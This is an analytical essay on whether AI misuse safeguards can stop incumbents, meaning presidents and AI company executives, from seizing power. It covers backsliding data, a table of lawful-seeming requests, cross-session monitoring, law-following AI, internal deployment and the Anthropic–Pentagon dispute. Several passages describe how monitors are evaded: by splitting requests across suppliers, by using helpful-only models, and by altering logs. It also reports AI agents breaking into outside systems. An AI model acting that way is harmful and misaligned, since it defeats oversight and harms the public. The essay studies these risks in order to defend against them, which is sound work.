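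**A leader who begins with modest aims.** A minister uses AI to plan a merger of two agencies under her control because she thinks they work badly apart. A year later she finds their combined records useful against a political rival, and a year after that she uses AI to exploit them so that no rival can win an election. Her last use of AI is deliberate and harmful, so premise 1 is true of it. Her first use made the rest possible, but it probably wasn't misuse by any definition that requires harmful intent, and even a monitor that knew her intentions would have found nothing wrong with it.

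An AI company's chief executive might become convinced that a rival is about to release a system nobody can control, and take over the government to stop it. She doesn't want to hurt anyone, but her motive doesn't change what she intends. A man who robs a bank to pay for his daughter's operation still intends to rob the bank, and the executive intends to take away other people's say over their government, even if she thinks the result will justify it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow for such cases when they warn that an aligned AI will pursue bad outcomes if the people it serves have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". Premise 1 still holds here if "harm" includes the loss of political control. But she may be harder to stop than a cynic, because her sincerity could win over colleagues, and a model that would refuse an openly selfish request might comply with hers.

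A president who has lost his majority asks an AI adviser how he can go on governing effectively. The adviser recommends a sequence of emergency measures that would leave parliament powerless, and he approves it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the user supplies the harmful objective, but this president supplied a fairly ordinary one. If he understood what the measures would do, approving them made the plan his own, just as a general is responsible for an attack that his staff designed. If the adviser hid the outcome from him, the case is closer to misalignment. The case is harder if he had a rough idea of the outcome, liked it, and preferred not to ask for details, because there may then be no clear fact about what he intended.

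In some cases nobody intends to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an "unintentional power seizure", in which governments come to depend on a company's highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. Premise 1 doesn't cover this case, and defenders of the misuse view needn't claim it does, because their view is about deliberate acts.

One response to these cases is to drop the intent condition, as the security vocabulary VERIS does by counting non-malicious acts as misuse. Intent matters in criminal law partly because a conviction can mean prison and disgrace. A model's refusal to help disable a parliament's network harms the user much less, so a developer can reasonably base the refusal on the act without proving what the user wanted. This works for acts that are suspicious in themselves, but refusing to help with mergers like the minister's would obstruct many honest administrators.

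### Grace and Ngo on sorting by intent

Some writers conclude that the problem is sorting disasters by who wanted them. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, begins with the usual scheme, in which misuse means the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment means the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident means it came about through error, against the wishes of those in power.

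In Grace's counterexample, a businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone keeps buying such systems, they will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles while expecting serious climate change. Eventually the AI systems devote all available resources to keeping some twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful, and the future is worthless. This sounds like misalignment because the outcome reflects the AI's strange values, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly accepted the bargain. Or the lawmakers who left the decision to him may just have made an error. Grace argues that outcomes come from choices made by several parties with different values, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's intentions. The case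 of the president and his AI adviser fits this description well.

Richard Ngo, who had worked on the question at OpenAI, went further in a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. When AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself, and what follows looks much like what would happen if the AI had started on its own. The technical work also overlaps. Developers have to monitor users for misuse and AI systems for misalignment, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Finding an AI that will suddenly turn on its overseers resembles finding a backdoor that a person planted, because in each case some input triggers a radical change in behaviour.

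Ngo also argues that the same misuse can call for opposite policies depending on who commits it. People usually discuss AI-assisted biological weapons as a danger from terrorists, and conclude that developers shouldn't release powerful models openly. But most of the worst biological weapons have probably come from states. A state will have the AI whether or not anyone releases it, so open release might be an advantage, because it would help everyone else prepare defences.

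In place of the old categories, Ngo suggested the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. He argued that we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. The size of the coalition matters more, because the danger from small coalitions comes from spreading AI widely, while the danger from large ones comes from concentrating it in a few hands. Ngo presented the talk as a provocation and admitted that he had no clear classification of coalitions, so his idea is better treated as a suggestion than as a finished theory.

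Ngo's suggestion also reduces the number of categories, but it fits poorly with the misuse view. It groups an executive's coup with a takeover by AI, because both are attempts to seize power, and it puts an ordinary scam in a separate category, even though the executive and the scammer are both misusers.

The main reply to Grace and Ngo is that people can still fix the problems in the old categories separately. If Bob's system had been aligned, it would have used its growing resources as Bob and the other owners wanted, and the future would not have filled with pointless companies. If a law had stopped businesses from buying such systems, the AI would never have had those resources. Either remedy might have been enough, even though the disaster had several causes. The law would have to bind everyone, since Bob gains little by refusing to buy a system if his competitors still buy them. Shah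 and colleagues take a similar approach to mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They would mainly combine the measures for misuse and misalignment, but they leave open whether some combinations need their own measures.

The categories also affect where researchers look for risks. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI system, so testers can in principle find it by examining the model. To find misuse, they have to examine the setting where people use it. A model that faithfully serves a president might pass every alignment test just before a coup, so it seems someone also needs to know who is in charge.

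Measures against human coups can also affect the risk of an AI takeover. In the online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report on coups, one commenter noted that governments might demand alignment audits to protect themselves against a human plot, and that these audits would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Other measures could increase that risk. Giving more groups access to the most capable systems might weaken a would-be dictator but create more opportunities for a misaligned system to escape control. Someone who treats the two dangers as one problem could easily overlook this trade-off.

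This defence of the old categories against Ngo holds that misuse and misalignment deserve separate names because they have separate remedies. The same test applies within misuse, so a defender of the misuse view who uses it has to accept a separate category for incumbents wherever stopping them takes measures that stopping a hacker does not.

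## Power gained through lawful steps

A hacker who splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking questions is still planning a crime, and a monitor that puts the questions back together can detect it. Monitoring works less well against a president who uses AI to weaken the courts, then the press, then the electoral commission. Each step may be legal, and so may the whole sequence. This is a problem for premise 4, the claim that existing misuse safeguards would be enough if developers strengthened them, because most of those safeguards are designed to detect a harmful act.

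Davidson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that some coup-related misuse is "continuous with perfectly legal activities (like lobbying)" and that some patterns might become visible only over many sessions. They recommend safeguards against such misuse despite these difficulties.

### How elected leaders dismantle democracies

Political scientists use "backsliding" for the gradual dismantling of democratic checks by leaders who already hold office. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes several forms, of which "executive aggrandizement" is the closest to the objection. In this form, an elected leader uses legal channels to weaken the checks on executive power one by one. Each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

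Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years in office. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control of the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 per cent of voters supported President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

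Bermeo counts executive coups, a different method in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. Democracies had five in the 1990s and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. She calls aggrandizement more common but supports this with cases rather than a count. Her figures are therefore better evidence that the openly illegal method declined than that the legal one grew.

In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes leaders who win elections and then use their mandates to dismantle, by law, the constitutional systems they inherited. She draws on cases such as Hungary and Venezuela and does not try to count them all. She argues that people can learn to recognise these leaders early because they tend to use similar legal methods.

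Opponents often fail to act in time. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) studies sixteen cases and concludes that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Bermeo explains that a change to voter registration or district boundaries can seem too obscure to bring people onto the streets.

The best-known counts of how democracies end are Milan Svolik's. His summary, *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), lists 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55, takeovers by elected leaders caused 27, and civil wars and popular uprisings caused the other eight. In the full study, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik uses a statistical model to test whether the risk of breakdown drops sharply at some point in a democracy's life and stays low. The risk of a coup does drop this way after about two decades, from about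 1 in 33 per year to 1 in 200. Svolik found no such drop for takeovers by elected leaders. Twenty-seven cases may be too few to reveal one, but the result suggests that an old democracy is more likely to be overthrown by its own leaders than by its army.

The most recent figures come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a country as "autocratizing" when its score on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy drops by more than 0.1 in total, through yearly falls of more than 0.01. By this measure, 44 countries were autocratizing at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues describe executive aggrandizement as the typical process of autocratization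 over the past 25 years.

None of these figures measures how often leaders take power by lawful means alone. Bermeo's category is lawful by definition. Svolik's 27 takeovers include some by leaders, such as Hitler, who abolished or manipulated elections, and V-Dem's 44 countries include several that had military coups, such as Myanmar and Niger. There is good evidence that elected leaders often dismantle democracies from within and that much of what they do is legal, but not that all of it is.

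### Ten requests from a president's office

Suppose a president with a majority in the legislature wants to stay in power indefinitely. Over eighteen months, the president's staff make ten requests to a general-purpose AI model.

| Request | Is it lawful? | Would a filter flag it alone? | What it adds to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rules that let ministers act without a vote for 90 days during severe floods | Yes | No | Creates powers the office can later extend |
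| Draft a bill lowering the retirement age for judges | Usually | No | Opens seats on the constitutional court |
| Rank 400 senior officials for dismissal | Depends on their contracts and the criteria | Only if the office asks about loyalty | Removes people who might refuse later orders |
| Rewrite the formula for placing government advertising in newspapers | Yes | No | Takes income from critical papers |
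| Draft a law making groups with foreign funding register with the state | In many countries | No | Burdens groups that observe elections |
| Search unfinished tax cases and choose which to prosecute first | Yes, unless politics decides the order | Only if the office names opponents | Ties up rivals and media owners in court |
| Design electoral districts that favour the governing party | In some countries | Possibly | Protects the majority that passes the bills |
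| Write the best legal case for renewing the flood powers without a vote | Yes, though the renewal itself is disputed | No | Gives the new judges an argument to accept |
| Plan a referendum campaign to end term limits | Yes | No | Lets the president run again |
| Draft an order postponing the election until the emergency ends | Usually not | Yes | Takes away the voters' chance to object |

A competent filter would stop the order postponing the election. It might also stop the ranking of officials, the choice of tax cases or the new districts if the staff worded those requests carelessly. But the staff could ask for officials who had been "slow to deliver the government's programme" and get much the same list. The other six requests are routine work for government lawyers and advisers. Bermeo describes the same difficulty with real laws. Established democracies regularly change their rules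 on elections, communications and associations, so it is often hard to prove that a change has a bad purpose.

The danger comes from these steps in combination. The new judges will hear any challenge to the flood powers. The officials most likely to leak the list of tax cases have already gone, and the newspapers that might have printed it are short of money. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal research notes, makes the general point that eroding one check makes it much easier to erode the others. By the eighteenth month, the constitutional court might uphold an order it would have struck down in the first month.

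The request the filter catches, to write the order postponing the election, is also the one for which AI matters least, because an aide could write it in an afternoon. Assessing 400 officials or reading thousands of tax files takes a large staff, some of whom might object. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit and make it easier to enforce the law selectively against opponents.

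### How long a power grab can stay lawful

Davidson and colleagues' own scenario, in which backsliding ends in a coup, is much less lawful than the ten requests. A head of state cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under a new agency, and gains exclusive access to AI that excels at political strategy and legal analysis. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He then uses AI to watch the population, sue opponents selectively, and carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. He blames the attack on a foreign state to justify emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

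Ordinary misuse safeguards would have a good chance of stopping the cyberattack, since a model trained to refuse cyberattacks should refuse this one. Without the attack, he would need another pretext for emergency powers. The electoral landslides and the lawsuits are harder to stop, since campaigning is legal and each lawsuit might have some merit.

Davidson and colleagues mention a case at the other extreme but leave it out of their analysis. An AI company with a lasting monopoly might grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources and became the government in practice. It might never break a law or even do anything illegitimate. If so, its rise wouldn't count as a power grab, which requires illegitimate control, and defenders of the misuse view needn't explain how to stop it.

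Most real cases probably fall between these two. Nord and colleagues report that in 28 countries members of the executive respected the constitution less in 2025 than in 2015, and that torture had worsened in 33. These figures cover all kinds of government, so we can't tell from them what share of elected leaders eventually break the law, but they make it doubtful that many power grabs stay lawful to the end. A leader who wants to be sure of winning elections will sooner or later be tempted to rig one, jail a rival on false charges or ignore a court.

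This helps the misuse view less than it seems to. The objection holds even if some steps are unlawful, as long as the lawful ones go far enough to make them easy. If the president has replaced the judges and senior officials, he may no longer need AI to break the law for him, because people will do it without being punished.

### Banning some lawful acts

Misuse rules can cover legal acts. Developers already train models to refuse some questions about dangerous pathogens, even though asking them is legal. Davidson and colleagues want similar rules for power grabs because some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, might not be illegal. They also propose that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that a company's AI not help executives undermine the board's oversight.

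Such rules have an advantage over the law because the president can't repeal them by winning a vote. If the legislature made it legal to dismiss officials for supporting the opposition, a model with a rule against loyalty lists would still refuse to write one. The rule also helps when the law is disputed, since the model doesn't need to know whether the list is legal.

These steps are hard to separate from ordinary politics, because presidents run on party programmes and a popular bill helps both the public and the party that passes it. A ban on serving partisan interests could cover nearly everything a president's office does or almost nothing, depending on how strictly the model applies it. A rule broad enough to stop the bill on judges' retirement would also stop honest pension reform. Davidson and colleagues add that overcautious rules are easier for a power-seeker to remove, because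 people whose productivity suffers under them will welcome the change.

Narrow bans on specific requests look more promising. An honest government seldom needs a list of disloyal officials or prosecutions chosen by party, so an AI that refused such requests would rarely hinder it. The bans would stop officials who asked openly, but would only slow those who took the care to find innocent-sounding criteria that produced the same names.

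### Looking for patterns across sessions

Catching the careful office requires reviewing its requests together. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers log what people do with the models and review it afterwards for suspicious patterns, along with information about each user's role and duties. A reviewing model might group the president's ten requests by office, identify which institution each one affects, and assess whether those institutions could still stop him if he carried out all ten. Developers already compare requests across sessions to catch hackers, so this part of the reply fits premise 4 well.

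The pattern is hard to interpret. A monitor that pieces together a cyberattack can compare it with known attacks, but the president's requests add up to a programme of government that some voters may have chosen on purpose. Bermeo points out that the institutions under attack are sometimes undemocratic, and that leaders can weaken them intending to deepen democracy. Many of Erdoğan's early measures, for instance, challenged military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials.

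One useful test is whether people could still undo the changes. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs reserve their term for power that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. It is easier for a later legislature to restore an advertising formula than for voters to restore an election that was never held. Under this test, a monitor would give less weight to how radical a programme was than to its effects on courts, elections and the press. It would still need to predict how new judges would rule, which is a political judgement.

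V-Dem's experience suggests that recognising the pattern in time is difficult. Nord and colleagues date Croatia's decline from 2012 and Cambodia's from 2015, but both countries joined the list of autocratizers only in the 2026 report. In Cambodia, small yearly changes took about a decade to reach V-Dem's threshold. Part of the delay is deliberate, because a high threshold prevents false alarms. An AI monitor would also have an advantage over the experts because it could read a draft bill months before anyone voted on it. Still, if thousands of specialists can take ten years to agree that a country is in decline, a developer's review team will often be unsure.

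False alarms may be less of a problem here than in monitoring for terrorists, who make up a tiny share of users. At the end of 2025, V-Dem classed 87 countries as democracies, and 13 of those were autocratizing. A monitor that flagged the governments of 90 per cent of the declining democracies and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other 74 would raise about 12 correct alarms and 7 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent, it would raise about 22 false alarms, nearly two-thirds of the total. These error rates are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the government is responsible for the decline, which isn't always true. In Peru, for example, some scholars blame the legislature. Still, declining democracies are common enough that their rarity alone wouldn't make such a monitor useless. The greater worry is the harm done by each false alarm, which would accuse an elected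 government of plotting against democracy.

A careful president can also divide the work so that no single developer sees the whole sequence. The justice ministry might draft the bill on judges, the tax authority choose the cases, and a party consultant plan the referendum, each using a different company's model. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalties can't compromise all of them. This is a sensible protection against disloyal suppliers, but it makes a government's own plot harder to detect unless someone can combine the suppliers' logs. The combined logs would be a detailed record of the government's private deliberations, and would give considerable power to whoever held them.

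### Training AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue for a different safeguard, in which developers design AI agents to comply rigorously with the law and refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to a principal and willing to break the law for them, especially if governments use them. In their view, the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as legal persons.

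Davidson and colleagues also list obedience to the law among their candidate rules. A government can hardly complain that a supplier's model obeys the country's own laws, though it could object to a company's political rules. The rule also interferes little with ordinary politics, at least when the law is clear. Of the ten requests, a model following it would refuse the order postponing the election and any prosecutions it could tell were political, but it would help with most of the others.

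Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for an AI to interpret unclear law and find a danger in each. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but this gives those people too much power, since they may have had intentions that no reader could detect. It could predict what a court or committee would decide, but a court that everyone's AI obeyed without question could stage a coup of its own. Or it could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, but then it might act on a loophole that human officials would never have taken seriously. A leader with better AI than anyone else could search for such loopholes, trying arguments until one persuaded the AI systems he needed. Davidson and colleagues don't choose among the three. Their firmest advice is to test the models and the written rules against as many strange cases as possible before relying on either.

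Recent American politics shows how often a model would face this problem. Nord and colleagues record more than 600 lawsuits against the Trump administration. When the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs, he imposed a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different legal provision. A law-following model would have had to predict the ruling, and afterwards it could properly have helped look for the new provision. A model would be of little use to any government if it refused whenever a court might later object. But if it helped whenever it could find a respectable argument, it would have written the case for renewing the flood powers and might then have been persuaded by it.

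The perpetrator can also change the law. Bermeo reports that in 2014 Turkey passed a law that let its intelligence agency collect "all information, documents or data from any entity in Turkey" without asking a judge. A surveillance system trained to obey the law might have required a judge's permission before that vote but not afterwards. Developers could train the model to obey the constitution instead, but leaders change constitutions too. Ecuador's 2008 constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority. Correa's party won 73 per cent of the seats in 2013, and two years later the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Developers could also train the model to obey the law as it stood on some earlier date, but then it would disobey every legitimate reform made since.

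Even so, a law-following model would force the president to change the law before using it, and changing the law usually takes time and a public vote. That gives opponents notice and voters a chance to respond. Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought re-election. These incumbents lost 22 of the 54 elections in countries that were still democracies, but only 8 of the 51 in autocracies. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the countries, but it is consistent with delay being most valuable early, while voters can still remove the president. Early on, though, most of the president's requests are lawful, and a model constrained only by the law will help with them.

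## Who would screen a developer or a government

Detecting a suspicious request is only useful if someone can stop the person who made it. When a stranger asks for help with a cyberattack, the alert goes to a company that loses little by closing the account. If the company's chief executive made the same request, the alert would go to one of his employees. Misuse safeguards need someone who can block the user's access to the model, and an incumbent may have nobody who can do that. This is a further objection to premise 4, the claim that stronger versions of the existing safeguards would be enough.

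### Who runs each safeguard

Incumbents pass identity checks, so the objection is about the safeguards that apply once someone has access. The table shows who writes, runs and can switch off each one. It assumes the chief executive uses his own company's model and the head of government uses one from a private supplier.

| Safeguard | Outsider | Developer's chief executive | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
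| Usage policy | The developer writes and enforces it. The user can accept it or leave. | His company writes it and his staff enforce it. He can order a new one unless the board stops him. | The supplier and the government negotiate it. The government can demand changes or buy elsewhere. |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains them. The user can try to trick the model but usually can't retrain it. | His researchers train them. He can ask for a version without them. | The supplier trains them. It may loosen them for official work or under pressure. |
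| Monitoring | The developer runs it and reads the alerts. | His security staff run it. He can exempt himself or replace them. | It may run on systems where the supplier can't read the results. |
| Bans | The developer closes the account. | An employee would have to suspend him, and he could overrule the employee unless the board stepped in. | The supplier can end the contract but may be unable to disable a copy already in use. |
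| Reports to authorities | The developer can tell the police. | The company decides whether to report its own chief executive. | The police may answer to the person in the report. |

The chief executive influences all five safeguards but doesn't fully control them. Security staff might refuse to exempt him, or tell a journalist that he asked. But this human check, which soldiers and officials also provide against a coup, weakens as AI systems take over the staff's work.

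A head of government at least faces a separate company with its own interests. That company could in principle screen a president as it screens any other user, but the president's government is also its customer and may be its regulator.

Authorities depend heavily on a company's willingness to report incidents, even when nobody there has deliberately done anything wrong. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary on AI companies, describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. A company would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet about a crime by its own chief executive.

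### Using a model inside the company that built it

When a bank uses an AI company's model, the AI company can watch for misuse by the bank's staff. Internal deployment has no outside provider to do this, because the same organisation trains the model, runs it, writes the rules for its use and keeps any logs.

Internal deployment can last a long time. Apollo Research's primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that the company finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. OpenAI described the second delay as caution, and it may well have been. Still, the people who can use a model during such a delay have a head start on everyone else.

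They may also have a version with fewer safeguards. For research, developers keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A chief executive with access to one wouldn't need a jailbreak. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives two more reasons to expect weaker protection inside a company. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want the most useful version have a reason to relax them. A company's reputation also depends mostly on how its public products behave. The primer acknowledges that much of this is speculative because companies disclose little about internal use.

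Some later evidence supports this. According to a *New York Times* report that Görgen summarises, OpenAI employees warned management that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Some months later, in July 2026, the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was plotting anything, but employees who had noticed a gap in monitoring couldn't close it without management's support. Closing it would presumably be even harder if a manager wanted the gap.

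The law may cover more of what companies do internally than this suggests. Apollo's researchers examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include internal use. Regulators might therefore be able to impose duties on internal deployment without new laws, although a company could argue for the narrower reading. There are precedents in other industries, such as the rules on dangerous biological agents and new chemicals, which limit access and use inside the organisations that handle them.

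But a duty to assess the risks of internal use doesn't by itself give anyone outside the company the power to stop its chief executive. In April 2025 the primer found no external oversight of what internally deployed systems could access, such as computing power, model weights or the company's own security tools. Under their own policies, Google and OpenAI also aim their misuse safeguards mainly at external deployment. Google's baseline internal controls apply to staff, but the people who administer those controls work for the company's leaders.

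### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier is at least independent of the government that buys its model. Anthropic tested that independence in 2026, when it refused to remove two limits on the American military's use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened, based mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

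American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

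On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He made a formal determination on 3 March.

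Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, the district court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and exceeded its authority under the law Hegseth had invoked. The government had first argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude through a backdoor, but it dropped most of that argument once it became clear that the company had no such access. The court also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

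The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk under that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

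On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

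### What a supplier's refusal can do

Nobody in this dispute alleged a power grab. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's stated objections were largely about what the model could do safely. Stead and Hobbs nevertheless call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risk that AI will concentrate power. That is reasonable if the warning is about how much pressure a state can put on a supplier, but it would be unfair to treat the dispute as evidence that anyone in the Pentagon was planning a coup.

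Anthropic's limits could have done little by themselves, and this is the most important detail for the misuse view. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the disputed usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. A leader willing to break the law to seize power would probably be willing to break a contract too.

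In an earlier episode, in 2025, Claude's trained refusals blocked some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A refusal can therefore stop a government user without anyone at the company watching. Removing the refusals also took the supplier's cooperation, which is encouraging if the supplier can tell public health work from an attack on a legislature. We can't tell from this case what a company would do if a president threatened it.

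Anthropic did hold out under a threat, at considerable cost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the appeals case, records evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the Pentagon could turn to other companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. When rivals have similar models, one supplier's refusal does little to keep a government from getting AI.

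A defender of the misuse view could reply that every supplier should adopt the same limits, which is the usual answer to a stranger who goes from one AI company to another. But a government, unlike the stranger, can punish a company for having high standards. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify treating its tools as a risk. If the full court accepts that reasoning, a company that trains its model to refuse certain official orders may give the government a legal reason to exclude it.

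The California ruling offers suppliers only limited protection. It prevents the government from punishing Anthropic for its opinions, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose its AI vendor. In April, after the two courts had split over temporary relief, the government technology publication MeriTalk reported that, as a result, other agencies could still use Claude, but the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts and defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work.

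There is also a democratic argument against letting a company screen a state at all. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeals case. One of its lawyers argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is serious because voters can't remove Amodei, and a supplier with control over an army's software could use it for its own ends, which is what Davidson and colleagues worry about when they discuss secret loyalties.

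But the objection is much weaker for unlawful operations, where a screen against coups matters most. A company that says in advance what its model won't do, and lets the government buy elsewhere, also has less power over an army than one that can secretly switch the model off. The difficult cases are again lawful steps towards unlawful control. A supplier that blocks these steps overrules elected officials, but allowing them may help make those officials impossible to remove.

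### How much of the risk involves governments

The lack of a screen matters more for the incumbents who are more likely to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from 26 November 2026 by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent.

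These figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at only about 11 or 12%, plus any risk from futures where they don't hold. The ranges nonplus gives are also wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The post appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which also published Davidson and colleagues' report on coups, so it isn't a fully independent check on their concerns.

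nonplus thinks company leaders are less likely to succeed alone because they have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The government can therefore screen a chief executive even if nobody inside the company can restrain him, but only if it notices in time, which long periods of internal deployment make harder.

The two largest routes to a power grab avoid that screen. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and a company under an autocrat is in a poor position to refuse him. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The two were supposed to restrain each other, and their partnership removes both restraints. Because the supplier would be part of the plot, its usage policy would do very little to prevent it.

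### Building a screen

It may still be possible to screen incumbents. Davidson and colleagues think some safeguards would survive even a determined leader, such as government oversight of AI companies and technically enforced terms of service, which nobody can remove unilaterally. Other measures become harder to remove if people understand why they exist.

Enforcing terms by technology would have addressed one weakness in the Pentagon case, since a supplier doesn't have to watch every prompt if its model is trained to refuse mass surveillance. The other weakness would have remained, because a government can still threaten or replace the supplier. A president can't alter such a model unilaterally, but a company under enough pressure may help.

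Model specifications could bind the developer as well as its customers. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 so that models serve what people value within firm boundaries, but OpenAI sets those boundaries.

A rule like Anthropic's could stop a chief executive who only types in a request, provided that the model he uses is trained to follow it. It wouldn't stop one who can order staff to retrain the model or who can use a helpful-only model. He could do either without changing Anthropic's published constitution. Anthropic wrote that document for general-access models, so a specialised version might not follow it anyway. The independent testers that Davidson and colleagues recommend would need to test the versions executives use, since the public version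 might behave perfectly.

**Logging** can reveal an order to retrain a model, as long as the person who gave the order can't edit the log. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that internally deployed AI systems may have permission to change the company's oversight mechanisms, so an executive might have an AI system alter the records without involving any staff. Sending a copy to someone outside the company would prevent this. A government would need to send its records to someone outside the executive branch. Claude Gov's risk scores illustrate the problem, because the supplier can't read them and so can't use them to enforce anything.

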